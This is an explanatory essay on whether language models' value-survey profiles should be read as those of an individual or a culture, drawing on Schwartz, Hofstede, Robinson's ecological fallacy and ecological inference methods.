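# Is a Language Model's Value Profile That of an Individual or a Culture?

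## What value surveys measure and three ways to read a model's answers

A value survey asks people what matters to them, or what they approve of, and turns the answers into numbers. Psychologists use such surveys mostly to compare individuals, while political scientists and management researchers use them to compare countries. Researchers have recently also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These researchers report the resulting set of scores, called a value profile, as the model's values.

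Take a single item. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received the question ten times in identical words and answered 10 every time. A researcher can read those ten tens in at least three ways:

1. They are one person's answers. The human data to set beside them are the answers of single respondents, plenty of whom also choose 10, so nothing about the model looks odd.
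2. They are a country's average. Now the comparison is with national means, and a 10 is bizarre. A mean reaches the top of the scale only if every respondent picks the top answer, and no country is that unanimous about homosexuality.
3. They are part of a position on a cultural dimension. The 10 goes into a formula together with the model's answers to nine other questions, on matters such as God, abortion and national pride, and out comes a point on a map of the world's cultures. GPT-4o came out at 3.66 on an axis that runs from "survival" to "self-expression" values. The single answer has no meaning of its own here, only a weight.

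A lack of variation also means different things under each reading. Ten identical answers suggest firm conviction in a person but would mean total agreement in a population, and a point on the map does not show that the answers were identical. GPT-4o's ten answers to the question about abortion did vary, with a standard deviation of about one point. We cannot tell from those numbers whether one respondent is wavering or several disagree.

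### Values, ratings and centered scores

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the questionnaires that many of these studies use. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. The order of importance matters most in this definition, because almost any action favors some values over others. For example, going to church may express tradition and conformity but does little for pleasure or excitement.

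By this standard, the homosexuality item measures an attitude, since it concerns one specific matter. A person might answer 10 because they care about equality, value independence, or place little weight on tradition. For this reason, Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer someone's values from a few opinions.

His Portrait Values Questionnaire is more indirect. Each item describes a person by what is important to them, such as being rich or thinking up new ideas. The respondent rates how much this person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The longest current version has 57 items, three for each of 19 narrowly defined values.

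To score a value, the researcher averages its three ratings to get a raw score *v*, then centers it by subtracting *m*, the respondent's average over all 57 items. The final score is *v* − *m*. Schwartz recommends a correction of this kind because some people call almost everything important while others stay in the middle of the scale. Suppose two people both average 5 on the security items. One rates nearly everything highly and has an overall average of 5, so her centered score for security is 0. The other has an overall average of 3.5 and gets +1.5, because he rates security higher than he rates most things.

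Because each value has three items, centering makes the 19 value scores add up to zero, so nobody can score high on everything and a rise in one score forces a fall in at least one other. The official manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), therefore specifies which analyses should use centered scores and which should not.

A value survey produces a list of scores for each person who takes it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses 959 such lists from a nationally representative sample of Americans. The same calculation works on a model's ratings. *STONIC* (2026), a project that profiles models' values in several ways, reports questionnaire scores for 14 openly downloadable model configurations: +0.84 for self-direction, +0.81 for universalism, and −0.64 for both conformity and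 tradition.

A model's "value profile" is a set of questionnaire scores, and we would need separate evidence to treat it as a guide to behavior. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that the questionnaire results in STONIC have a median rank correlation of only about 0.04 with what the same models write when they complete a described situation in their own words.

### Three systems, and what each one compares

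Schwartz's value circle describes the values of individual people. It arranges values by the goals behind them, so that neighboring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. For example, someone who values self-direction tends to value stimulation too and to care less about conformity. Broadly, the circle places openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposite self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into four, ten or 19 values, depending on their purpose. Samples from dozens of countries support this arrangement, but within each sample, researchers compared individual people.

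Geert Hofstede's dimensions are about countries. The Dutch social psychologist began with four, which he derived from surveys of IBM employees in 53 nations and regions, and the current set has six:

- power distance (how far people accept unequal power)
- individualism versus collectivism
- masculinity versus femininity (achievement and material success versus cooperation and tenderness)
- uncertainty avoidance
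- long-term orientation
- indulgence

According to Schwartz, the original dimensions distinguish national cultures but not individuals. The conditions of use in Geert Hofstede BV's *Research and VSM* allow the questionnaire only for matched samples from two or more societies, meaning groups that are alike in everything but culture, and rule out comparing individuals. Anyone can compute personal scores, but these "do not reveal your culture", because they mix the influence of a society with the peculiarities of one person. A single model that fills in the questionnaire has no matched group for comparison either.

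The Inglehart-Welzel map also appears to compare countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel placed each country on two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, family) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Each country's position is a national average of answers to ten questions, including the one on homosexuality. Two of the ten, on how happy respondents are and whether they have ever signed a petition, hardly concern values.

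Accounts of the map differ on whether its axes come from the answers of individuals or the averages of countries. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that best spread out the units in the data. They used 393,536 individual survey responses, found two components that together explain 39% of the variation, and only then averaged people's scores by country. Nguyen and Ahmad set out to follow them but ran the analysis on the average answers of 88 countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also describes the map as a product of national-level indicators. The weights that best separate people may differ from those that best separate countries, so two studies that place a model on the map may be using somewhat different axes.

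Scores from one of the three systems cannot be converted into scores from another. Didenko and colleagues note, for example, that a score on self-direction has no direct counterpart on the religious-to-secular axis. The question of which values the model has can therefore be answered only within a specified system.

### What stands between the question and the answer

A language model is first pretrained to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text written by many people. Post-training then shapes how it answers users. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. There are competing accounts.

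The prompt is the text a model receives, including the question and any instructions. It can describe a persona to answer as, such as a 40-year-old teacher who enjoys hiking. A model's default profile is the one it gives when nobody tells it whom to answer as, but the line between a default and a persona is blurry. Tao and colleagues measured what they call the default response with a prompt that began "You are an average human being", and the ten tens come from the same prompt. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) used a basic prompt about how much the person described "is like you". Taken literally, Tao's wording calls for an estimate about humanity, so 10 is a wrong answer because the average human being does not give it, whereas Rozen's wording calls for a self-description, which has no such outside check.

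Another setting, temperature, controls how random a model's output is. Near zero, the model almost always produces the likeliest next word. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and varied the prompt's wording instead of repeating the same prompt. Rozen and colleagues gave each model five prompts, running each one 300 times at zero and 300 times at 0.7. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs at zero produced 80 different texts. The setting is also disappearing from some newer systems, and developers on OpenAI's forum reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that those models reject it.

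This matters for the abortion item, where GPT-4o's answers varied. The spread of a model's answers depends partly on a sampling setting that the researcher or the company chooses, and no such setting exists for a human population such as Norway's.

### Levels of analysis and measurement invariance

A level of analysis is the kind of unit that researchers compare, such as moments in one person's day or different people. A person's heart rate is faster at moments when they exercise more, but people who exercise more tend to have a slower resting heart rate. Anyone who used the first relationship to predict the second would get the direction wrong.

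Value researchers usually distinguish three levels: occasions within one person, people within a country, and countries. Repeated runs of one prompt are most like measurements of one person on different occasions. Didenko and colleagues cite an old statistical warning against pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent cases. Ten runs of GPT-4o are not a sample of ten people unless someone shows that each run represents a different person.

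The analyst also chooses the level, because the same human answers can be analyzed at several levels. Rozen and colleagues compared their models with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* had four earlier models complete the 57-item questionnaire ten times each and used published data from a sample of the same size in 49 nations. Such data can yield thousands of personal profiles, 49 averages, or the correlations between values within each group, and a model can resemble one of these without resembling the others.

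A questionnaire has measurement invariance when it relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. A bathroom scale that reads correctly on tiles may read two kilograms light on a thick carpet, so comparing one person's reading on tiles with another's on carpet is a poor way to compare their weights. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) formally defines invariance as the condition that, for a fixed level of the trait, the distribution of answers does not depend on the respondent's group.

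They found that personality tests fail the condition when used to compare humans with the models of that time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to agree with statements describing an extravert and also with those describing an introvert. Centering would remove this yes-saying from a Schwartz profile, where all items are worded in the same direction, but it cannot correct for items that measure something different in the model.

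A model's answers can depend on how the prompt labels the numbers on the response scale. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer European survey questions in the role of real respondents. On some items, the simulated answers put the countries in reverse order, and the error disappeared when the prompt described the ends of the scale in words.

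### What has the profile, and what is a fair comparison?

The three readings of GPT-4o's answers mix up two questions. The first is what kind of thing has the profile. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each response draws one member, and they run tests on both assumptions. The second is whether the fair comparison is with single respondents, national averages, or scales that researchers built from differences between countries.

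Even if everyone agreed that a model is like an individual, researchers would still need to decide whether to compare it with Americans or with people from 49 countries, and to find out whether the survey items work the same way for the model as for those people. The agreement might also apply to only one persona, leaving open how the model behaves in another.

Even if everyone accepted national averages as the right standard of comparison, being close to one would not show whether the answers come from a person, a population or a fictional character, since all three can be close to a country's average. Tao and colleagues found GPT-4o only 0.20 map units from Finland, its nearest country. But their procedure gives every human respondent a position on the map before averaging, so a single person can land next to Finland too, including someone in Ghana whose views are unusual there.

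Success in one comparison does not guarantee success in another either. Wang's study used silicon sampling, in which researchers prompt a model with many personas and treat the answers as a survey sample. Adding the country's name to personas that gave only age, birth year and gender raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the match with individual respondents stayed negligible in every condition.

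## How correlations change when people are averaged into groups

Data on real people, like Wang's simulated answers, can give different results for individuals and for groups. The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using figures from the 1930 US census.

A correlation runs from −1 (one thing always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to +1. Many sociologists in Robinson's day wanted to learn about individuals but had only percentages for areas such as cities or states. They correlated the percentages and read the result as a fact about people. Robinson chose traits that the census had also recorded for individuals, so he could compare the correlation across areas with the correlation across individuals.

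| | 97 million persons aged 10 and over | 48 states | Nine census regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between race and illiteracy has the same sign for individuals and for regions, but its size is very different. About 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate. Since most people in both groups could read, race was a weak predictor of whether a given person could. Across the nine regions, however, the percentage of Black residents predicted the illiteracy rate almost perfectly.

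For immigrants, even the sign changes. About 10% of the foreign-born and 3% of the native-born were illiterate, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population read well. (Some of Robinson's state figures were wrong. The corrected state correlation is −0.46, weaker but still negative.)

### Splitting a correlation into two parts

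One equation connects the correlation among all people, the correlation between group averages, and the correlation among people in the same group. To derive it, take two values, *x* and *y*, that a survey has measured in many countries. A person's distance from the overall mean of *x* has two parts:

person − overall mean = (country mean − overall mean) + (person − country mean)

The same goes for *y*. The covariance of *x* and *y* is the average, over all people, of the distance on *x* times the distance on *y*. Multiplying out the two sums gives four products. Two of these combine a country part with a personal part, and they average to zero because the personal parts cancel out within each country. That leaves:

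cov_total = cov_between + cov_within

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so we also need to split the spread. Let η² (eta squared) be the share of a value's variance that lies between countries. It would be 1 if everyone agreed with their compatriots and only countries differed, and 0 if all countries had the same mean. The standard deviation of the country parts is then η times that of all people, and the standard deviation of the personal parts is √(1−η²) times that of all people. Substituting these gives:

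r_total = r_between·η_x·η_y + r_within·√(1−η_x²)·√(1−η_y²)

Here r_between is the correlation between country means, with each country weighted by its population, and r_within is the correlation between the personal parts, pooled over all countries. Robinson gave the same equation, solved for r_between.

Suppose that 10% of the variance in each value lies between countries, that r_between is +0.60, and that r_within is −0.30. The between-country correlation then gets a weight of 0.10 and the within-country correlation a weight of 0.90:

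r_total = 0.60 × 0.10 + (−0.30) × 0.90 = 0.06 − 0.27 = −0.21

In this example, countries that care more about *x* also tend to care more about *y*, while people who care more about *x* than their compatriots tend to care less about *y*. Even a correlation of +1 between countries would only bring the total correlation to −0.17.

Country probably explains less than ten percent of the differences in people's values. McSweeney's *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013), a critique of research on national culture, collects lower estimates. Hofstede estimated 4.2% from his own data, and a review of studies on individualism found 1.2%. At 4.2%, the total correlation in the example would be −0.26, close to the within-country figure.

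When groups differ more, the relationships between and within groups can nearly cancel. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), which warns against inferring causes from county-level health data, has a table of 16 hypothetical people in four groups. The table's two variables correlate at +0.998 across the group means, −0.94 within the groups, and −0.07 across all 16 people. The last correlation is close to zero because 65% of the variance in one variable and 26% in the other lies between groups, enough for the positive relationship between groups to offset most of the negative relationship within them.

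The equation also explains why correlations between groups are often so large. Solving for r_between requires dividing by η_x·η_y, which is small when the groups are similar. Averaging over many people cancels out most individual differences, so a slight pattern that remains can produce a strong correlation. Robinson noted that merging states into regions lowers η further, which is the main reason his regional correlations are stronger than his state ones. A correlation of 0.9 between countries may therefore describe only a small share of the variation among people.

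The correlation between groups can equal the correlation among all people. If η is the same for both variables, this happens only when the correlation within groups also has that value. Robinson considered this so unlikely in practice that he told researchers to assume the correlation between groups differs from the correlation among all people.

### Four errors

The ecological fallacy, which the sociologist Hanan Selvin named in 1958, is to infer a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) illustrates it with the US presidential election of 1968. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents, but his votes there came from white people. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said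 they had supported him. In neighboring South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, so inferring Black voters' preferences from the county results happens to give the right answer there.

The reverse ecological fallacy is the assumption that patterns found among individuals also hold among groups. In the 2004 presidential election, 62% of voters with incomes over $200,000 chose George W. Bush, compared with 36% of those with $15,000 or less. The pattern reversed among states, where Bush won the 15 poorest and John Kerry won nine of the 11 richest. In research on values, the error often involves a whole construct, as when researchers score countries on a scale built from differences between people without checking that its items also correlate across countries.

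In Simpson's paradox, a relation holds within every group but reverses when the groups are pooled. This can happen without anyone correlating group averages. For example, suppose two values correlate at +0.30 within every country and at −0.90 between countries, and 40% of the variance in each lies between countries. The pooled correlation is then 0.18 − 0.36 = −0.18. If only 10% lay between countries, the pooled correlation would be +0.18. At 10%, even a perfect correlation of the opposite sign between countries could not reverse a within-country correlation stronger than about 0.11. So pooling people from many countries will rarely flip the sign of a sizable correlation between values, even though the country averages may well show the opposite sign. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, liken both this paradox and the ecological inference problem to leaving a relevant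 variable out of an analysis.

The fourth error, treating a group's mean as the score of its typical member, can occur without any correlation. Suppose 80% of people in country A score 40 on some scale and the other 20% score 95, while half of country B score 45 and half score 55. Country A has the higher mean, 51 against 50, although nobody in A scores near 51. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from A will have the lower score 80% of the time.

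A description of a group may not fit any of its members. McSweeney repeats Schwartz's example of a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group because its members are decisive and disagree. He also borrows a distinction between level errors and structure errors from the psychologists Fons van de Vijver and Ype Poortinga. A level error is assigning a group's score to an individual, such as calling a Japanese person collectivist because Japan has a collectivist score. A structure error is using a concept at a level where it does not apply. Scoring a single chatbot on a dimension that exists only between countries risks a structure error.

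### Can we recover individuals from averages?

Despite Robinson's warning, researchers sometimes have to infer individual behavior from group totals because they have no other data. This is called ecological inference. Ballots are secret, for example, but US courts that hear voting-rights cases need to know whether racial groups vote differently.

Freedman, Klein and colleagues (2009), in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, a reprint of a 1998 review, start with a precinct of 500 registered voters, 100 of them Hispanic. A Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes there. Write *h* for the unknown number of those votes that came from Hispanic voters:

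| | Voted for the candidate | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | *h* | 100 − *h* | 100 |
| Not Hispanic | 90 − *h* | 310 + *h* | 400 |
| Total | 90 | 410 | 500 |

In 1953, the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that the totals limit the possible values of the cells. No cell can be negative, so *h* lies between 0 and 90. The candidate's support was therefore between 0% and 90% among Hispanic voters and between 0% and 22.5% among the others.

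These bounds require no assumptions, but they can be so wide that they rule out almost nothing. In this precinct, the correlation between being Hispanic and voting for the candidate could be anywhere from −0.23 to +0.94. Cho and Manski reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of employed women in Chicago in 1940. The totals limit the share of white women who worked in domestic service to between 1.6% and 8.8%, but the share of nonwhite women could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

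Also in 1953, the statistician Leo Goodman described what it would take to get a single answer. We need at least one more precinct, so let us invent one with 300 Hispanic and 200 other voters, where the candidate gets 170 votes. We also need what Goodman called the constancy assumption, that members of a group vote the same way wherever they live. If *a* is the candidate's support among Hispanic voters and *b* the support among the others, then:

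100*a* + 400*b* = 90

300*a* + 200*b* = 170

The solution is *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.10. With many precincts, researchers fit a regression line through the precincts and extend it to an imaginary one where everyone is Hispanic. Goodman did not recommend this for general use. Cho and Manski explain that he wanted to make clear how strong the assumption is. It implies, for instance, that white people in all-white neighborhoods vote just like white people in mixed ones.

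The neighborhood model instead assumes that ethnicity makes no difference within a precinct, so the candidate had the support of 18% of both groups in the first precinct and 34% of both in the second. Overall, that is 30% of Hispanic voters and about 23% of the others. The same data now give a gap of less than 7 points instead of 40. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, prove that the neighborhood model's gap always equals the regression's gap multiplied by η². Here η² is the share of the variance in ethnicity that lies between precincts, and it equals one sixth in this example.

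Cho and Manski present the neighborhood model to show how much the result depends on the assumptions. But its inventors, Freedman, Klein and Everett, called it more plausible than Goodman's regression and a better fit to the data. They consulted for the law firm representing Los Angeles County in a voting-rights suit.

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King complained that existing methods often gave nonsensical answers, such as 115% of Black voters choosing the Democrats. Regression can do this because nothing keeps the line between 0% and 100% when it is extended beyond the data.

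King's method combines regression with Duncan and Davis's bounds. In the precinct above, each possible *h* gives a pair of support rates, one for Hispanic voters and one for other voters. When plotted, these pairs form a line from 0% among Hispanic voters and 22.5% among others to 90% among Hispanic voters and 0% among others. Every precinct has its own line. King assumed that the true pairs cluster around a single peak. He estimated the cluster's position and spread from all the lines together, then used that estimate to find the most likely part of each line.

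Freedman and colleagues tested the method on data whose true values they knew. They found that its estimates were far off, that its diagnostics did not reliably reveal failure, and that the neighborhood model was more accurate. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that they had misunderstood or misrepresented both his approach and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data and software. In *Rejoinder to King*, Freedman, Klein and colleagues (reprinted 2009) maintained that the method works when its assumptions hold, but that its diagnostics do not show whether they do.

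Later work mostly supports the critics on this point. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's method, like Goodman's regression, relies on the strong assumption that a group's average behavior does not vary systematically with the makeup of the places where its members live. They also tested several methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records each voter's race and party registration. In the file, 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. A newer method that adjusts for differences between precincts, such as income and distance from a city, came closer but still overestimated it.

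Researchers can also estimate a range instead of a single value. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* (2020), which King later co-wrote, derives bounds for such ranges and tests them on 8,430 datasets with known answers. Elzayn and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming only the direction of effects. They used county totals to study Covid-19 vaccination by political party, and assumed that the difference between Republicans and Democrats in the same county runs in the same direction as the difference between "red" and "blue" counties among people of the same party. This put the vaccination rate between 61% and 81% for Democrats and between 33% and 56% for Republicans. To support the assumption, though, they used the health records of about a million individuals.

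### When the group is the subject

Correlations between groups are still useful for answering questions about groups. Robinson was criticizing researchers who used them to learn about individuals. Someone who wants to know whether states with more police have less crime should compare states, while keeping in mind that the states also differ in other ways.

Groups also have features that no member has, such as laws, and these can affect individuals. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* (2025) accepts that causes ultimately operate on individuals but adds that a group's characteristics can change what happens to its members. For example, Elzayn and colleagues note that many health policies are local, so a Republican's chance of being vaccinated may depend on the county as well as on the person's own politics, which a study that ignored counties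 would miss.

Some epidemiologists think the warnings since Robinson have gone too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticizes the belief that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the truth than those among groups. Idrovo (2011) reports in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy* that some authors consider the individualistic fallacy just as important to recognize as the ecological one.

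This defense covers Hofstede's dimensions as long as they describe countries. McSweeney objects that Hofstede ignored his own warning against applying them to individuals and used country scores to explain how people behave. A real relation across countries would not justify applying it to individuals.

### The same averages fit many populations

The problem of inferring individual behavior from group averages is older than Robinson's paper. In 1919, William Ogburn and Inez Goltra tried to work out how Oregon's newly enfranchised women had voted. King illustrates their problem with two equal-sized precincts, which we can take to have 100 voters each. In one, 40% of voters are women and 40% of voters oppose a measure. In the other, both figures are 60%.

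The same precinct totals fit at least two populations. In one, every woman opposed the measure and no man did, which is what the totals might suggest. In the other, 80 of the 100 men and only 20 of the 100 women opposed it. The correlation between being a woman and opposing the measure is +1 in the first population and −0.60 in the second.

Data from more precincts would not solve the problem because, as Cho and Manski point out, each new precinct adds one equation and two unknowns. The bounds may sometimes be narrow, but reaching a single answer always requires an assumption that we cannot confirm from the totals.

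Country averages on a value survey don't determine how values correlate among people within a country. Suppose the survey measures how much each person cares about *x* and *y*, and we shuffle the *y* scores among people in the same country. Each country's averages stay the same, and so does the correlation between countries. But the correlation within countries can change completely, because one person's *x* score may now be paired with another person's *y* score.

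A language model that reproduced every country's average on every item would therefore fit many different populations. In some, people who care more about *x* than their compatriots do would also care more about *y*, and in others they would care less about *y*. To find out which of these populations the model resembles, we would have to compare it with data on individuals.

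## How human values are organized among persons and among countries

The shuffling example shows that values could go together in one way among people and in another way among countries. Psychologists can test whether this happens because they have collected answers from individuals in dozens of countries. They can correlate two values among the people of a country, correlate the same two values among country averages, and compare the results.

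If the same items group together among persons and among countries, the two structures are isomorphic, and a list of values made for people also works for countries. Otherwise persons and countries need separate lists, and anyone profiling a language model has to choose between them before asking any questions. Hofstede and Schwartz both concluded that countries need their own list, but the evidence is much stronger for Hofstede's questions than for Schwartz's.

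### Ten values for people, seven for societies

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) distinguished ten individual values by the goal behind each: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He presented evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. In 2012, he and his colleagues divided the ten into 19 narrower values.

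According to *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020), Schwartz saw individual values as responses to people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with others, and the needs of groups for survival and well-being.

For countries, Schwartz started again from the problems that every society must solve to survive. Most other researchers had let their data suggest the dimensions, whereas he worked out the problems first, as Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe*, explain. Each problem has two opposite solutions:

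| Problem | One solution | The opposite solution |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the line between individual and group | Autonomy: people pursue their own ideas (intellectual autonomy) and pleasures (affective autonomy) | Embeddedness: people find meaning in the group and keep up its order and traditions |
| Getting people to work together without damaging the social fabric | Egalitarianism: people see each other as equals and cooperate voluntarily | Hierarchy: people accept their assigned roles and the duties that come with them |
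| Deciding how to use people and nature | Harmony: people accept and preserve the world as it is | Mastery: people try to direct and change it |

Counting autonomy twice, there are seven cultural value orientations. They also form a circle, and a culture that stresses one orientation tends to play down the one opposite it.

A society's values may need a separate list from an individual's because one solution to a social problem can require different things of different people. In Schwartz's theory, hierarchical cultures value power and wealth but also humility. His theory of individuals places humility under tradition, not power, and someone who craves power is probably not especially humble. But a society with ranks needs some people to command and others to defer, so both values could be strong in that society but held by different people.

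Schwartz nevertheless measures both sets with the same questions. For the seven orientations, he averages the answers of each country's respondents and regroups the items. The scoring formulas that Dülmer and colleagues give for a 21-item questionnaire reveal how little regrouping this takes. Embeddedness combines the items for conformity, tradition and security, and affective autonomy combines those for hedonism and stimulation. Intellectual autonomy, hierarchy and mastery simply take over the items for self-direction, power and achievement. Only universalism breaks up: its item on caring for nature becomes harmony, while the other two join benevolence to form egalitarianism. (The paper's own list of items disagrees with these formulas about two of the 21. It places listening to people who are different under intellectual autonomy, for instance, while the formula counts it toward egalitarianism.)

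Apart from the nature item, each of the seven orientations is either an individual value under a new name or a combination of adjacent values on the individual circle. This suggests that the two structures are not very different.

### Hofstede's questions among countries and among employees

Hofstede reduced the IBM employees' answers to one figure per question and country, either a mean or a percentage. He then ran a factor analysis on these country figures, rather than on individual employees' answers, to find sets of questions whose scores rose and fell together. The sets became his dimensions, and he used a formula to turn each country's figures into a score on each dimension, usually between 0 and 100.

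He did check whether the same questions also went together among individuals. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, reproduce his correlations for power distance and uncertainty avoidance, the only two dimensions for which he published them:

| Pair of questions | Among employees | Among 53 countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Power distance** | | |
| Employees not afraid to disagree / manager seen as autocratic or persuasive | −0.05 | −0.44 |
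| Employees not afraid to disagree / preference for a consultative manager | +0.03 | +0.53 |
| Manager seen as autocratic or persuasive / preference for a consultative manager | +0.07 | −0.53 |
| **Uncertainty avoidance** | | |
| Wanting rules kept / planning to stay in the job | +0.14 | +0.58 |
| Wanting rules kept / feeling stress | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Planning to stay in the job / feeling stress | −0.11 | +0.44 |

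Brewer and Venaik average the correlations in the employee columns, ignoring their signs, and get 0.05 for power distance and 0.08 for uncertainty avoidance. These averages overstate how well the questions fit together, because two of the correlations have the wrong sign for a scale. For example, countries where more employees have autocratic managers have fewer employees who want a consultative one, but an individual employee with an autocratic manager is, if anything, slightly more likely to want a consultative one. If we count correlations as positive when they fit the scale and negative when they don't, the averages among employees are 0.00 and 0.01. The sum of one person's answers to the three questions therefore measures nothing that the questions have in common.

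Hofstede explained that countries can have a pattern that people lack because a culture can produce different and even conflicting reactions in different individuals. Suppose life in one country makes people anxious about the future. Some insist on rules, others cling to their jobs, and others just feel stressed. Each reaction occurs in 30% of people there but only 10% of people in a calmer country, and nobody has more than one. All three averages are then higher in the anxious country, so the reactions correlate positively between countries, even though they correlate negatively among people within each country.

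Hofstede warned that cultures are not "king-size individuals". When we describe a person as anxious and rule-abiding, both traits belong to that person. A country that scores high on uncertainty avoidance may have many stressed people and many who insist on rules, but they need not be the same people.

Brewer and Venaik call it a "measurement" ecological fallacy to apply such a scale to individuals. Robinson's census figures concerned race and illiteracy, and it is clear what illiteracy means for one person, whereas Hofstede's data don't establish what high power distance would mean for one person. Brewer and Venaik also reject the common defense that Hofstede's scores describe large groups of people even if they don't fit every member. Adding respondents makes an average more precise, but it doesn't make three unrelated answers measure a trait.

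Brewer and Venaik document the mistake in five articles from leading business journals. One article explains chief executives' pay partly by how much people in individualist countries care about their own interests. Brewer and Venaik chose the five because they clearly contained the mistake, so we can't infer from them how common it is.

Brewer and Venaik's case is weaker for GLOBE, a large study of middle managers in 62 societies that also produced national scores. GLOBE's researchers tested whether four questions about the orderliness of life measure a single factor within societies and between them. A loading measures how closely a question follows the factor, up to a maximum of 1. The loadings were 0.70 to 0.93 between societies but only 0.37 to 0.58 within them, which the researchers called extremely weak. If one factor explains the answers, the correlation between two questions is the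 product of their loadings. That gives correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 between societies and 0.14 to 0.26 among managers in the same society. The questions are correlated at both levels, though less strongly among individuals, so Brewer and Venaik go too far in concluding that the dimension does not exist at the individual level.

The GLOBE questions also differ from Hofstede's in being about the respondent's society. A typical one is whether most people "in this society" lead highly structured lives. Two managers from the same country who answer differently are disagreeing about their country, and their answers may be weak evidence of their own values. Such a question can therefore yield a good national score and still be a poor choice for profiling a person.

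### Comparing the two structures directly

Hofstede and Schwartz each analyzed countries separately from individuals. Separate analyses with separately named results may produce two different lists even if the underlying structures are nearly the same. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues, including Schwartz, measured the similarity directly in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (2010). They used answers from 53 and 66 countries to the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire in which people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their life.

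Fischer and colleagues first used multidimensional scaling to turn correlations between items into maps, both for individuals' answers and for country averages. On these maps, items that correlate strongly lie close together and items that conflict lie far apart. A map's orientation is arbitrary, because rotating or flipping it doesn't change the distances between items. They therefore used generalized Procrustes analysis to rotate, flip and resize the maps until they matched as closely as possible, and then measured how far apart the same items still were.

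The maps were substantially similar but not quite isomorphic. Fischer and colleagues tested possible reasons for the differences and found two that explained part of them.

The small number of countries is one reason a map of countries could differ from a map of individuals. A map of individuals can draw on thousands of people, while a map of countries has one data point per country. In a sample of 53 countries, the correlation between two unrelated values will fall between about −0.27 and +0.27 in 19 cases out of 20, and 66 countries only narrow this range to ±0.24. Some items will therefore end up in the wrong place on the country map by chance, so the two maps would differ somewhat even if the true structures were identical.

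Some items do belong with one group of values among individuals and with another among countries, as Schwartz's theory predicts for humility. Such shifts are a reason to check each item before using it at a new level of analysis, but they do not require a different theory for countries.

Dülmer and colleagues provide a partial check with newer data from 361,269 people in 39 European countries and regions. They counted eastern and western Germany separately and split Belgium and Switzerland by language. They used a two-level factor analysis, which divides the variation in each item into differences among people within a country and differences between countries, then fits a separate set of factors to each part. Both sets were in roughly circular order, except for harmony, which this questionnaire measures with a single item.

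The country-level part of the model was weak, though. The researchers had to merge hierarchy with mastery, and the two kinds of autonomy with each other, because each pair was so highly correlated. Even then, embeddedness correlated at 0.91 with the merged hierarchy-mastery factor. The model also fit the country data poorly until the researchers looked at where it failed and allowed seven items to count toward a second orientation. Because they assigned the items to different factors at the two levels from the start, their results cannot show whether one set of factors would have fit both.

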